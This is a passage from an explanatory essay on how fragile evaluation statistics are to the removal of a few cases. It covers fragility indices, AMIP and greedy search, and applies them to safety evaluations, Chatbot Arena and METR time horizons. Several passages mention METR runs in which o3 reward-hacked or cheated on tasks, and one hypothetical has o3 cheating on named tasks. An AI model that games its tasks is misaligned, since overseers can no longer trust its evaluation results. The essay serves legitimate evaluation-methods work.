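A single transcript can barely move an average score when the scale has a fixed maximum, but financial losses have no maximum. Suppose 1,000 transcripts include 29 failures that cost $100 each and one that costs $97,100. The average loss is $100 per transcript, but only $2.90 without the most expensive one. If the threshold is $10, the removal count is one. Removing individual transcripts can therefore be informative for financial losses, although it reveals little for pass/fail data.

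Shuffling doesn't help with a case like this, because whichever prompt receives the $97,100 loss will always be the worst. Evaluators need to know how often the loss would happen again. If it occurred once in ten samples of a prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the probability that the prompt elicits it runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so the average loss is almost unknown. Running that prompt a few hundred more times would be a better use of money than adding more prompts.

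The choice of scale can also determine the result. Suppose graders give 29 minor failures a score of 1 and one catastrophe the maximum score. If the maximum is 10, the catastrophe accounts for about a quarter of the total. For the same transcripts, its share rises to 78% with a maximum of 100 and 97% with a maximum of 1,000. Evaluators should choose the scale before grading and have a reason for how much worse it rates a catastrophe than a minor failure.

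### The fragility index

Medical researchers have a similar test for drug trials. In *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) defined the fragility index for trials that compare how many patients in two groups have an event such as a heart attack. Starting from a statistically significant result, they take the group with fewer events, change one patient from no event to an event, and recalculate the p-value. They repeat this until the p-value reaches 0.05. The index is the number of patients they changed.

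In one hypothetical trial, one of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, against nine of 100 on a placebo. In another, the numbers are 200 of 4,000 and 250 of 4,000. Both trials have a p-value of 0.02. One more heart attack in the small trial's drug group raises its p-value to 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, so its fragility index is 1. In the large trial, one more heart attack makes no noticeable difference to the p-value.

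Walsh and colleagues calculated the index for 399 trials from five leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. One trial, which tested magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks, had reported 24% fewer deaths but had an index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

The main objection to the index is that it adds little to the p-value and the size of the trial. Among the 399 trials, the median index was 3 for p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, 11 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, and 26 for those below 0.001. The index also rose with the number of events. *The fragility index*, a review of 123 trials in head and neck cancer, found a similar correlation with sample size. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), who defend the index in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, agree that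 it works as another test statistic. Rejecting results with a low index therefore amounts to using a stricter significance test.

The objection seems right, and removing single transcripts has the same weakness. The index depends only on the number of patients and events in each group. Two trials with the same totals would therefore have the same index, even if all the benefit came from one hospital in the first trial and every hospital showed a benefit in the second. Researchers would have to remove hospitals to tell the trials apart, just as evaluators have to remove prompts.

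The index is more informative when compared with the number of patients whose outcomes are uncertain. Of the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients they lost contact with, 53% had lost more patients than their index, so the missing patients could have changed the conclusion. Evaluators can compare the transcript removal count with grader errors in the same way. If 30 of 1,000 outputs are failures, 21 must be removed to bring the failure rate below a 1% threshold. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of safe outputs would produce about 20 false failures, nearly enough to explain the gap between 3% and 1%.

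Alexander and colleagues object instead that the index relies on unusual patients. In their simulated trial of 800 people, changing seven outcomes makes an insignificant difference significant, but all seven people have to come from the 15 in the control group who had the event, fewer than 2% of the participants. Their alternative measure is the number of people one would have to pick at random before most groups of that size contained enough people whose changed outcomes would reverse the result.

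Researchers running a drug trial may reasonably care most about typical patients, but evaluators use this test to find the unusual prompts. Choosing prompts at random would defeat that purpose. In the concentrated evaluation, evaluators would have to choose 80 of the 100 prompts to have a better than even chance of including all three bad ones. In the scattered evaluation, they would need about 75 to include 23 failing prompts, so the two evaluations would look almost the same.

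### Removing studies from a meta-analysis

The closest medical counterpart to removing prompts is in meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. When the studies disagree, researchers want to know whether one or two of them account for the disagreement. They often measure it with I², the percentage of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce.

Patsopoulos, Evangelou and Ioannidis (2008), in *Sensitivity of between-study heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, standardized two ways to test whether a few studies account for most of a meta-analysis's heterogeneity, measured by I². The sequential method removes the study whose absence lowers I² most, recalculates, and repeats until I² falls below a threshold. The combinatorial method tries removing groups of studies together. They applied both methods to 1,011 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database,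 a large collection of medical reviews, and to 50 from genetics. Removing one or two studies brought I² below 50% in 86% of the Cochrane meta-analyses that had started above 50%.

Part of that result is probably automatic, because the method searches for the studies whose removal reduces disagreement most, and many meta-analyses contain only a few studies. The result is therefore probably weaker evidence than it looks that disagreement usually comes from a few studies. Comparing it with what chance alone would produce would show how much of it is automatic.

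In *Heterogeneity in meta-analysis should be expected and appropriately quantified*, Higgins (2008) questioned whether a threshold for I² makes sense, because if all the studies disagree with one another, a researcher could keep removing them until only one is left. In their reply, *Heterogeneous views on heterogeneity* (2008), Patsopoulos and colleagues compared two simulated meta-analyses with almost identical I² values of about 84%. They had to remove only one study to eliminate the measured disagreement in the first, but four in the second. Almost the same I² can therefore result from disagreement that is concentrated in one study or spread across several, just as a 3% failure rate can result from concentrated or more scattered failures.

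The sequential and combinatorial methods usually removed about the same number of studies, but they often chose different ones. Patsopoulos and colleagues therefore advise caution about deciding afterwards which studies caused the disagreement. The same caution applies to METR's third and fourth tasks, which nearly tied. A removal count of three is fairly secure given the cases METR found, but the claim that the steganography tasks matter more than the kernel task is not.

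Removing one unit at a time can also remove more units than necessary when they differ in size. Suppose o3 had cheated in all 10 runs of task A, 12 of 150 runs of task B, 12 of 150 runs of task C and none of 1,000 runs of other tasks, and the goal is to get the rate below 1%. The procedure removes A first, because that lowers the rate most. Removing B next leaves 12 cases in 1,150 runs, or 1.04%, so a third removal is needed. Removing only B and C would have been enough, since that leaves 10 cases in 1,010 runs, or 0.99%.

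For a plain failure rate, evaluators can find the smallest number without trying every combination. If unit *i* has *k*<sub>i</sub> failures in *n*<sub>i</sub> outputs and the threshold is *t*, its excess is

*e*<sub>i</sub> = *k*<sub>i</sub> − *tn*<sub>i</sub>.

The overall rate is above the threshold exactly when the units' excesses sum to more than zero, so removing the units with the largest excesses first brings the rate below the threshold in the fewest steps. In METR's data, with a 1% threshold, the excesses sum to 34.85. Optimize LLM Foundry contributes 20.79, the Rust task 11.72 and the steganography tasks 5.82. Removing any two of these leaves the sum positive and removing all three makes it negative, which confirms that three removals are needed.

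### Zero failures after removal

The outputs left after removing every failure don't give a valid bound on the model's failure rate, because they were selected for having no failures. When a model produces no failures in *n* independent outputs, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After the fifth removal, METR's data contain 1,118 runs with no known reward hacking, and applying the formula to them would give a misleading bound of 0.27%.

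That bound is invalid. The formula works because a model with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once in *n* outputs, so a clean record is evidence against a higher rate. If evaluators remove every unit that contains a failure, the record will be clean whatever the model's failure rate is. In *Graphical plots for investigating heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, Song similarly objects that excluding outlying trials selects trials by their results instead of their designs and doesn't make the meta-analysis more credible.

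The error can be large. Suppose a model fails 3% of the time on each of 100 prompts, and evaluators sample each prompt ten times. About 26 prompts will have at least one failure. Removing them leaves about 740 outputs with no failures and an apparent upper bound of 0.4% on the failure rate. The true failure rate on the remaining prompts is still 3%, because they produced no failures only by chance.

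To get a valid bound, evaluators have to collect new outputs after deciding which prompts to remove. In the concentrated evaluation, they could sample the 97 remaining prompts another ten times each. If none of the 970 new outputs failed, the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that the average failure rate on those 97 prompts was below about 0.3%. The bound would not cover any other prompts, including new ones resembling the three they removed.

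## Finding influential cases when the estimate comes from a fitted model

Removing the units with the largest excesses works for a failure rate because evaluators can calculate each unit's excess from its own failures and outputs. But many results in AI evaluation come from a fitted model. Evaluators may fit a line to see whether harm increases as conversations get longer, turn users' votes into ratings, or fit a curve that relates an agent's success to the length of the task. These results often depend on transcripts other than the most alarming ones.

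### Why the worst transcript may have no influence

Suppose evaluators give 100 conversations a harm score from 0 to 10 and fit a straight line to see whether the score rises with the number of turns. The conversations have 10 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the fitted slope is 0.03 points per turn. The worst transcript is a 10-turn conversation that scored 9 points above the line. Removing it doesn't change the slope, because a point at the average length raises the whole line without tilting it. Another conversation had 40 turns and scored only 3 points above the line. Removing that one changes the slope from 0.03 to about −0.03, so harm now appears to fall as conversations get longer.

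For a line fitted by ordinary least squares, the usual method, the influence of case *n* on the slope is

*ψ*<sub>n</sub> = (*x*<sub>n</sub> − *x̄*) *e*<sub>n</sub> / Σ<sub>m</sub> (*x*<sub>m</sub> − *x̄*)²,

where *x*<sub>n</sub> is the number of turns, *x̄* is the average and *e*<sub>n</sub> is the residual, the distance of the score above or below the line. The denominator here is 100 × 5² = 2,500. The 10-turn conversation has an influence of 0 × 9/2,500 = 0, and the 40-turn one has 30 × 3/2,500 = 0.036. A case needs both an unusual position and an outcome that the line doesn't predict.

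With one predictor, a transcript's position is easy to see on a chart. With ten predictors, a transcript's length, topic and language can each be ordinary while their combination is very unusual, and nobody would notice this by reading down a list of scores.

### Too many groups to try

Dropping every possible group of cases and refitting the model each time would avoid formulas, but it takes too long even for small groups. The 33 years of computing mentioned earlier was for groups of only four among 400 cases. For the 16,500 households in the Mexican loan study, trying every group of 16, about 0.1% of the data, would take more than 10<sup>46</sup> years at one second per fit.

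### How AMIP finds a group

AMIP uses derivatives instead of a search. Each case gets a weight *w*<sub>n</sub>, which is 1 if the case is in the data and 0 if it is not. Most fitting methods also work with weights between 0 and 1, so the estimate becomes a smooth function of the weights. Its slope with respect to *w*<sub>n</sub>, taken where every weight is 1, shows how the estimate changes when case *n* counts for slightly less.

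The method applies to any estimate *θ̂* that solves an equation of the form

Σ<sub>n</sub> *w*<sub>n</sub> *G*(*θ̂*, *d*<sub>n</sub>) = 0,

where *d*<sub>n</sub> is the data for case *n* and *G* measures how hard that case pulls the estimate up or down. At the solution, the pulls balance. Least squares and logistic regression, the standard model for pass/fail outcomes, both have this form. So does a plain average, for which *G* is the case's value minus *θ̂*.

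The influence score *ψ*<sub>n</sub> is the derivative of the estimate with respect to *w*<sub>n</sub> when all the weights are 1. Differentiating the equation gives

*ψ*<sub>n</sub> = −[Σ<sub>m</sub> ∂*G*(*θ̂*, *d*<sub>m</sub>)/∂*θ*]<sup>−1</sup> *G*(*θ̂*, *d*<sub>n</sub>).

The second factor is the case's own pull, and the first converts it into a change in the estimate. In a model with several coefficients, the bracket is a matrix and evaluators read off the entry for the coefficient they care about. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the estimate as a straight-line function of the weights, then predicts the result for any set of weights:

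*θ̂*(*w*) ≈ *θ̂* + Σ<sub>n</sub> (*w*<sub>n</sub> − 1) *ψ*<sub>n</sub>.

According to this formula, dropping a case lowers the estimate by its score, and dropping a group lowers it by the sum of the scores. Dropping the cases with the largest scores therefore lowers the estimate most, and dropping those with the most negative scores raises it most. Evaluators sort the scores and go down the list until the predicted estimate crosses the decision threshold. This requires fitting the model once, doing one quick calculation per case and sorting the results.

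Finally, the evaluators drop those cases and fit the model again. If the new estimate is on the other side of the threshold, they have found a group whose removal reverses the conclusion, even if the approximation was poor. If the estimate does not cross the threshold, some other group might still reverse the conclusion, so AMIP cannot prove that the conclusion is robust.

The formula gives each failure a score of (1 − 0.03)/1,000 = 0.00097 when the failure rate is 3% across 1,000 outputs. Dropping 21 failures should therefore lower the rate by 2.04 percentage points, to 0.96%. Recalculating the rate without them gives 0.92%. Both methods also agree that 21 is the smallest number of failures that must be dropped to bring the rate below 1%. To remove whole prompts, evaluators add up the scores of each prompt's outputs and sort the prompts by their totals.

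The same steps work for statistical significance if evaluators replace the estimate with the end of its confidence interval nearest the threshold. That endpoint also changes smoothly with the weights.

### One household in 16,500

In the Mexican loan study, Broderick and colleagues computed the influence scores in a fraction of a second. One household had a score of −4.95, so removing it should raise the estimated effect of the loans by $4.95, from a loss of $4.55 to a gain of about $0.40. When they refitted the regression without that household, they got the predicted gain, and the standard error fell from $5.88 to $3.19.

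This regression only compares the average profit of households that were offered loans with that of households that were not. If the two groups were about the same size, the household's two-week profit must have differed from its group's average by roughly $41,000. The household either was in the loan group and had an enormous loss, or was in the comparison group and had an enormous profit. The figure could also be a recording error. The influence score can't distinguish between these explanations, but it identifies which of the 16,500 records to check.

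Removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55. Removing a different set of 14 gave a significant loss of $10.96. An analyst could therefore get a statistically significant result in either direction by discarding less than 0.1% of the sample.

### Signal, noise and shape

Broderick and colleagues explain these results with three quantities. The signal, Δ, is the distance between the estimate and the decision threshold. The noise measures how much the influence scores vary:

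noise = √[ (1/*N*) Σ<sub>n</sub> (*Nψ*<sub>n</sub>)² ].

The shape is the sum of the scores of the dropped cases, divided by the noise. It depends on *α*, the fraction of cases dropped, and on whether a few cases have much higher scores than the rest. Multiplying noise by shape gives the largest change that AMIP predicts, so a conclusion fails the test when

signal/noise ≤ shape.

The shape is at most √(*α*(1 − *α*)). It reaches this maximum when the dropped cases all have one score and the remaining cases all have another.

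For a failure rate of 3% and a threshold of 1%, the signal is 0.02 and the noise is √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.171, so the ratio is 0.117. The ceiling for dropping 1% of the outputs is √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0995, which is below 0.117, so the conclusion holds whichever 1% the evaluators drop. The actual shape at 1% is 0.057. If the evaluators drop 2.1% of the outputs, the shape reaches 0.119, which is above 0.117, and the conclusion fails.

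Readers can often do the first part of this calculation from a published result, without the data, because the noise is the standard error multiplied by √*N*. If the ratio is above the ceiling, no group of the size they have in mind can reverse the finding, to within the accuracy of the approximation. If it is below, they need the influence scores to know whether such a group can.

The unit of removal matters here too. When we count prompts instead of outputs, the noise is still 0.171 in the concentrated evaluation but only 0.046 in the scattered one, where every failing prompt fails once in ten samples. The ratios are 0.117 and 0.44. Dividing each noise figure by √100 gives the clustered standard errors calculated earlier, 1.71 and 0.46 percentage points.

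### Why a larger sample may not help

The standard error is the noise divided by √*N*, so it shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of dropping a fixed share of the cases does not. If the influence scores follow a bell curve, dropping the most influential 1% of cases moves the estimate by 0.0266 times the noise at any large sample size. That is about a quarter of a standard error with 100 cases, 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 and 27 with a million. Beyond about 5,400 cases, dropping 1% can move the estimate by more than the usual 95% margin of error.

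AMIP describes how far the estimate would move if the next population lacked a particular small group of cases. A standard error doesn't cover that change because it assumes the next sample is drawn at random from the same population.

A study of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, illustrates the difference. Oregon allocated places by lottery, and having insurance raised the share of people who did not describe their health as poor by 9.9 percentage points. The standard error was 1.8 points, so the estimate was 5.5 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would consider very secure. But the sample had about 23,500 people, and 5.5/√23,500 is only 0.036. Broderick and colleagues changed the sign of the effect by dropping 155 people, or 0.66% of the sample. Dropping 219 made the effect statistically significant in the opposite direction.

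Such results can occur even when the model is correct and the data contain no freak observations. In a simulation, Broderick and colleagues generated 5,000 cases from a straight line with a slope of 0.5 and bell-curve errors, then fitted a straight line to them. When the errors were large compared with the spread of the predictor, dropping less than 1% of the cases could reverse the sign of the fitted slope.

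Trimming outliers is not a reliable fix either. Researchers studying Progresa, a Mexican programme of cash payments to poor households, tested whether the payments also increased spending by better-off households in the same villages. They had already excluded households with consumption above a set limit. Even so, in both of the later survey periods, removing three more observations was enough to make the effect on better-off households statistically insignificant. The effect on poor households was much more robust. In the last period, changing its sign required removing 697 observations, or 6.6% of the sample. The test can therefore distinguish robust findings from fragile ones, even within one study.

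Outliers still matter, but mainly because they increase the noise. In the Mexican loan study, removing one household reduced the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, so that household accounted for about 70% of the squared standard error. A reader who saw only the wide confidence interval would know that the estimate was uncertain, but not that one household was responsible.

Findings of "no significant difference" are particularly easy to overturn in large samples by removing a few cases. The estimate in such a finding is within about two standard errors of zero, and that distance becomes very small as the sample grows. Removing some small fraction of the data will then always make the difference significant. If evaluators compare two models on a million prompts and find no significant difference, it would be unfair to call the result fragile for this reason. They should test a conclusion with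 a meaningful threshold, such as "the failure rates differ by less than half a percentage point".

### Where the approximation breaks down

The straight-line formula becomes less accurate as evaluators remove more data. In the scattered evaluation, AMIP predicts that they must remove 29 prompts to bring the failure rate below 1%, but the true number is 23. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) derives the size of this error for a simple average. The formula misses a share of the true change equal to the share of cases removed, so the error is negligible when evaluators drop 1% of the data but reaches 23% of the change when they drop 23%.

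AMIP's error can be much larger when the estimate is close to a limit it cannot cross. Broderick and colleagues combined seven studies of small loans in one model, which included a standard deviation for how much the effect varied between countries. Standard deviations can't be negative, and this one was already small, at about 0.10. AMIP identified 177 observations whose removal should have reduced it to about 0.02, but when the researchers refitted the model without them, it rose to about 0.86. Evaluators who fit a model with a similar term for variation between scenario families could get the same kind of error if the families differ little.

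Influence scores understate the effect of removing a case with high leverage. Leverage, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far the fitted line at a case would move if that case's outcome moved by one unit. In least squares, the exact effect of removing one case is its influence score divided by 1 minus its leverage. The 40-turn conversation had a leverage of 0.37, so removing it changed the slope by 0.036/0.63 = 0.057, rather than the 0.036 given by its influence score. The error did no harm here because either change was large enough to reverse the slope.

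AMIP can miss the most influential case when that case has extreme leverage. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1, then added one point a million units away along both axes. That point alone moved the fitted slope to about 1. Because the fitted line passed almost exactly through the point, its residual was almost zero and its influence score was about a billionth of its real effect, so AMIP picked one of the ordinary points instead. The outlier would have been obvious in a plot of the data.

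### How one case can hide another

Masking is harder to spot, because removing any single case can leave the estimate almost unchanged. Suppose 100 cases lie on a line through the origin with a slope of −1, half at *x* = 1 and half at *x* = −1. Two more cases both lie at *x* = 100, *y* = 100. A line through the origin fitted to all 102 cases has a slope of 0.99. Removing either of the two distant cases lowers the slope only to 0.98, because the other still pulls the line towards it. Adding the two effects suggests a slope of 0.97 without both cases, but the actual slope is −1.

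Calculating the effect of each single removal exactly doesn't solve this. Huang and colleagues prove that as two such cases move further out together, the sum of the effects of removing each one alone shrinks to zero, but the effect of removing both does not. The error comes from adding up the separate effects, which AMIP always does.

Greedy search works like the one-at-a-time procedure for failure rates. It refits the model after every removal, so it avoids the addition. Once the first distant case is gone, removing the second changes the slope from 0.98 to −1, so the second case's influence is easy to see.

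The same thing could happen in a safety evaluation that includes several near-copies of one unusual prompt. Dropping any one copy would barely change a regression coefficient because the others would remain. Grouping the copies into a scenario family before the analysis prevents this masking, but only if the evaluators realise that the prompts are related.

### Which search methods work

Huang and colleagues compared how well seven search methods could find a small group of cases whose removal reverses the sign of a regression coefficient. They used six datasets, three simulated and three from published data, and each contained such a group making up less than 1% of the cases.

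| Dataset | Cases to drop | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | about 1 | about −1 |
| Small distant cluster with its own downward trend | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52 | −0.99 |
| Main group with almost no spread in the predictor | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40 | −1.04 |
| Activity of two genes in mouse brain cells | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536 | −0.003 |
| House prices and pool area | 3 of 340 | 207.78 | −6.66 |
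| Body measurements of sparrows | 1 of about 130 | −0.69 | 0.40 |

The second dataset is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses in the combined data. The main group and the distant cluster both slope downwards, but the cluster is above and to the right of the main group, so a line fitted to all the points slopes upwards. In the third dataset, the ten distant points supply nearly all the variation in the predictor, and the other 1,000 provide almost no information about the slope.

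AMIP adds up the approximate effects of single removals, and Additive One-Exact adds up the exact effects. Greedy AMIP and Greedy One-Exact also use approximate and exact effects, respectively, but refit the model after every removal. The remaining three methods, NetApprox and two versions of FH-Gurobi, treat the problem as mathematical optimisation and apply only to least squares. Huang and colleagues also timed the methods on 75,000 simulated cases with up to 50 predictors.

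| Method | Datasets solved, of 6 | Time with 50 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| AMIP | 1 | 0.03 seconds |
| Additive One-Exact | 2 | 0.05 seconds |
| Greedy AMIP | 5 | 63 seconds |
| Greedy One-Exact | 6 | 76 seconds |
| FH-Gurobi | 1 | 4 minutes |
| FH-Gurobi with a better starting point | 4 | over an hour with only 10 predictors |
| NetApprox | 5 | 60 minutes |

Only Greedy One-Exact solved all six. Greedy AMIP failed on the single outlier, where refitting can't help because the first choice is already wrong. The optimisation methods took much longer and still failed on some of the real data. NetApprox, for example, gave the correct number of sparrows to remove but selected the wrong sparrow.

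Huang and colleagues were looking for data on which the methods would fail, so AMIP's one success in six doesn't measure its success rate in ordinary use. They thinned out the housing and sparrow data so that the influential cases made up nearly 1% of the total. They also report real analyses in which every method succeeded. In the economics studies that Broderick and colleagues examined, refitting nearly always confirmed AMIP's prediction. Huang and colleagues' comparison is still a good reason not to accept a reassuring result from AMIP alone, especially when some cases have high leverage.

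Greedy search also fails on some datasets that researchers have constructed, although Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset where Greedy One-Exact does. Nor is it guaranteed to find the smallest group, as the earlier example with tasks A, B and C showed. This rarely matters in practice, because an evaluator should be about as worried if three prompts out of 10,000 can reverse a conclusion as if two can. The comparison covers only the sign of a least-squares coefficient, so it is still unknown how the methods rank for logistic regression, ratings or significance tests.

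### What evaluators can afford

AMIP's main advantage is speed, which safety evaluators often don't need. Least squares has a shortcut that gives the exact effect of removing any one case without refitting. Other models have to be refitted once for each remaining case before each removal, but a safety evaluation may have only 100 prompts. Removing up to ten of them one at a time takes 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 fits, or 16 minutes at one second per fit. With 1,000 prompts, the same ten removals take nearly 10,000 fits, or a little under three hours.

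AMIP becomes useful when fits are slow or there are tens of thousands of cases. Evaluators can then use it to produce a shortlist, refit without the shortlisted cases, and run the exact greedy search on a smaller set of candidates that includes every case with high leverage. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) may make this compromise unnecessary for some models. Its method handles millions of observations on a single processor thread, and the original fit takes most of the time. The paper also warns that someone could steer a result by using influence scores to choose which records to include, and it recommends transparency as the safeguard.

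Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, advise using the approximation with at least a hundred observations and preferably a thousand. With fewer, researchers may be able to calculate the effects of removal exactly. Shiffman and colleagues compared gene activity in healthy and diseased cells, using models similar to logistic regression. Hundreds of results changed when they dropped a single cell out of more than 1,000.

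They also examined the list of the ten gene groups most associated with the disease. AMIP is hard to apply to rankings because a rank changes in jumps and so has no useful derivative. Shiffman and colleagues worked around this by calculating influence scores for individual genes and using them to search for changes in the list. Dropping one cell could replace two or three of the top ten groups, and dropping less than 2% of the cells could replace at least half.

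Rare outcomes can cause the fitting to fail. If evaluators use logistic regression to compare failure rates across topics and remove the only failures on one topic, the estimate for that topic has no finite value. Shiffman and colleagues had a similar problem with genes that were active in very few cells. If a coefficient becomes enormous after evaluators remove a case, they should check whether the fitting failed in this way before reporting that the case was influential.

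### Bayesian models

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a hierarchical Bayesian model for small, clustered evaluations. Analysts usually fit such models by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of plausible values for the unknown quantities rather than solving an equation for one best estimate. Nguyen and colleagues adapted AMIP to these models. Their influence score for a case is the covariance, across the draws, between the quantity of interest and the case's log-likelihood, which measures how well each draw fits the case. If draws with a higher failure rate tend to fit a case better, that case is pulling the estimated failure rate up.

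Analysts can calculate the scores from the draws they already have, without refitting the model. In a Bayesian version of the Mexican loan study, the original fit took three minutes and the influence calculation took less than five seconds. The calculation predicted that dropping at most 0.1% of the households would change the sign of the effect, and refitting the model without them confirmed this.

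But the scores are noisy because they come from a limited number of random draws. Nguyen and colleagues therefore put a confidence interval around the predicted result of removal. If the whole interval is beyond the threshold, they call the conclusion non-robust. If the interval includes the threshold, they make no judgement and recommend more draws. For the loan study, 4,000 draws were too few to tell whether removing up to 1% of the data could produce a statistically significant gain, although removing only 15 households had been enough in the ordinary regression.

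The influence scores are noisiest for the most influential cases. In one simple model, a case's influence grows in proportion to its distance from the average, but the random error in its score grows with the square of that distance. The method was accurate for the loan regression and gave mixed results for hierarchical models. Evaluators would want hierarchical models for clustered safety data, so they should refit the model after removing the suspected prompts. If there are only a few dozen prompts, they can refit without each one in turn.

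## What removal has shown about AI rankings and capability estimates

Researchers have tested two kinds of widely quoted AI results by removing some of the data: leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, and METR's estimates of the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. On one leaderboard, removing two votes changed which model came first. In METR's data, removing five tasks changed the estimate for one model substantially.

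### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user sends a prompt to two models and picks the better response or declares a tie. The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into a ranking by giving each AI model a score *θ* and assuming that model *i* beats model *j* with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *θ*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>). Fitting it means finding the scores that make the votes most likely. A model that scores 0.2 higher than another should beat it about 55% of the time.

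In their leaderboard study, Huang and colleagues compared models in pairs instead of searching whole rankings. The top five models stay the same as long as each of them scores higher than every model outside the five. With 45 models, this requires checking at most 5 × 40 = 200 pairs. They started with the pair whose scores were closest and used AMIP to find the votes that did most to keep the higher model ahead, including votes on its matches against other opponents. They then dropped those votes, refit the model and checked whether the order had reversed. They could stop at the first reversal, because one is enough to change the top five. Testing about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

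They applied the method to seven sets of votes on AI models and, for comparison, to two sets of sports results. Language models cast the votes in two of the seven sets.

| Dataset | Votes or matches | Removals that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by language models | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
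| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, votes by language models | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Refitting confirmed all nine reversals. Removing smaller groups of votes may also cause them, because AMIP can miss votes that mask one another and the researchers did not run the slower greedy search. The 92 votes for MT-bench are therefore an upper limit on the fewest that must be removed.

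The counts also depend on how analysts treat ties. In the first version of the study, Huang and colleagues discarded ties and had to drop nine of the remaining 39,716 Chatbot Arena votes to change the leader. With ties included, dropping two votes was enough.

### Two surprising votes

Those two votes decided which of two preview versions of GPT-4 came first. In one, a user asked how to write Python code that other people could install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. That answer was much less detailed than the GPT-4 preview's and broke off mid-word. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the suggestions from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, many of which had little to do with C++.

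Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1, a newer model, to compare the responses. It favoured the GPT-4 preview both times and rated the differences 4.5 and 5 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant one response was clearly better. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in the 2026 MIT News article *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* that such users may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

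Upsets like these are influential because a vote's pull on the scores is the difference between the actual result and the predicted probability. If the Bradley–Terry model gives a leading model a 90% chance of winning, a loss has a pull of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally good opponent. The search would therefore tend to select upsets even if every voter had been careful. Upsets are not evidence of error in themselves, since a model with a 90% chance of winning should lose one match in ten. Removing one preview's most surprising losses while keeping its rival's gives that preview an unfair advantage, which is fine as a diagnostic but would be a poor way to correct the ranking.

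### Why MT-bench was harder to change

Huang and colleagues think MT-bench was more robust because its data was better. Its creators wrote the questions by hand, emphasizing reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, and recruited 58 expert annotators, mostly graduate students. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, uses prompts that anonymous visitors submit. The researchers also saw far fewer ties in MT-bench, so its questions may separate models more clearly.

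This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate vote quality, because the leading model in MT-bench was also further ahead. In the data without ties, it won 63% of its direct matches against the runner-up, while the Chatbot Arena leader won 55%. Careless voting also can't explain why removing 17 of nearly 110,000 NBA games changed the top-ranked team.

The percentage of votes that must be dropped to reverse a ranking probably also depends on the number of competitors. In Chatbot Arena, every dropped vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places. The more models a leaderboard includes, the smaller the share of votes that involve any given pair, so a reversal requires dropping a smaller percentage of the total. The average player took part in 20% of the matches in the tennis data, which covers ten players, while the average team took part in 4% of the games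 in the basketball data, which covers 50 teams. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor way to compare the quality of leaderboards.

### Near-ties

If two models are almost equally good, a few votes will decide which comes first, and this seems to explain much of the Chatbot Arena result. Huang and colleagues also removed votes at random. Removing 1% changed the Chatbot Arena leader in 23 of 100 trials, and removing 0.1%, about 57 votes, changed it in three. In the other eight datasets, the leader never changed in the 1% trials.

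Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing every match that involved the second-placed model. They then had to drop 38 votes, instead of two, to change the leader. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, they had to drop 63, still only about 0.1% of the original votes. The near-tie therefore explains why the number was as low as two, but the leader's advantage over weaker rivals also depended on a small share of the votes.

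More votes wouldn't necessarily make a ranking less sensitive to the removal of a few, because the gap between two almost equal models stays small however many people vote. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk on the same work, notes that this kind of sensitivity does not disappear as data accumulates.

Chatbot Arena's operators partly allow for near-ties by also publishing a ranking based on confidence intervals. They calculate these by bootstrapping, drawing many new datasets at random from the original votes and refitting the ranking model to each. A model moves down a place only for each rival whose whole interval is above its own, so several models can share first place. Dropping 29 votes, which is more than two but only 0.05% of the total, still changed which models were in first place. So few votes can matter because a tiny change can move a model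 into or out of the group if its interval barely overlaps or barely misses the leader's.

The result casts doubt on which of the two GPT-4 previews was the best model, but not on whether both were among the best, so someone choosing between them would have lost little by picking the wrong one. A leaderboard that lists models in order doesn't show this distinction, and a company that wants the top model for its own work may pay more for a difference that depends on two people's opinions about programming questions.

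### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it from about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is

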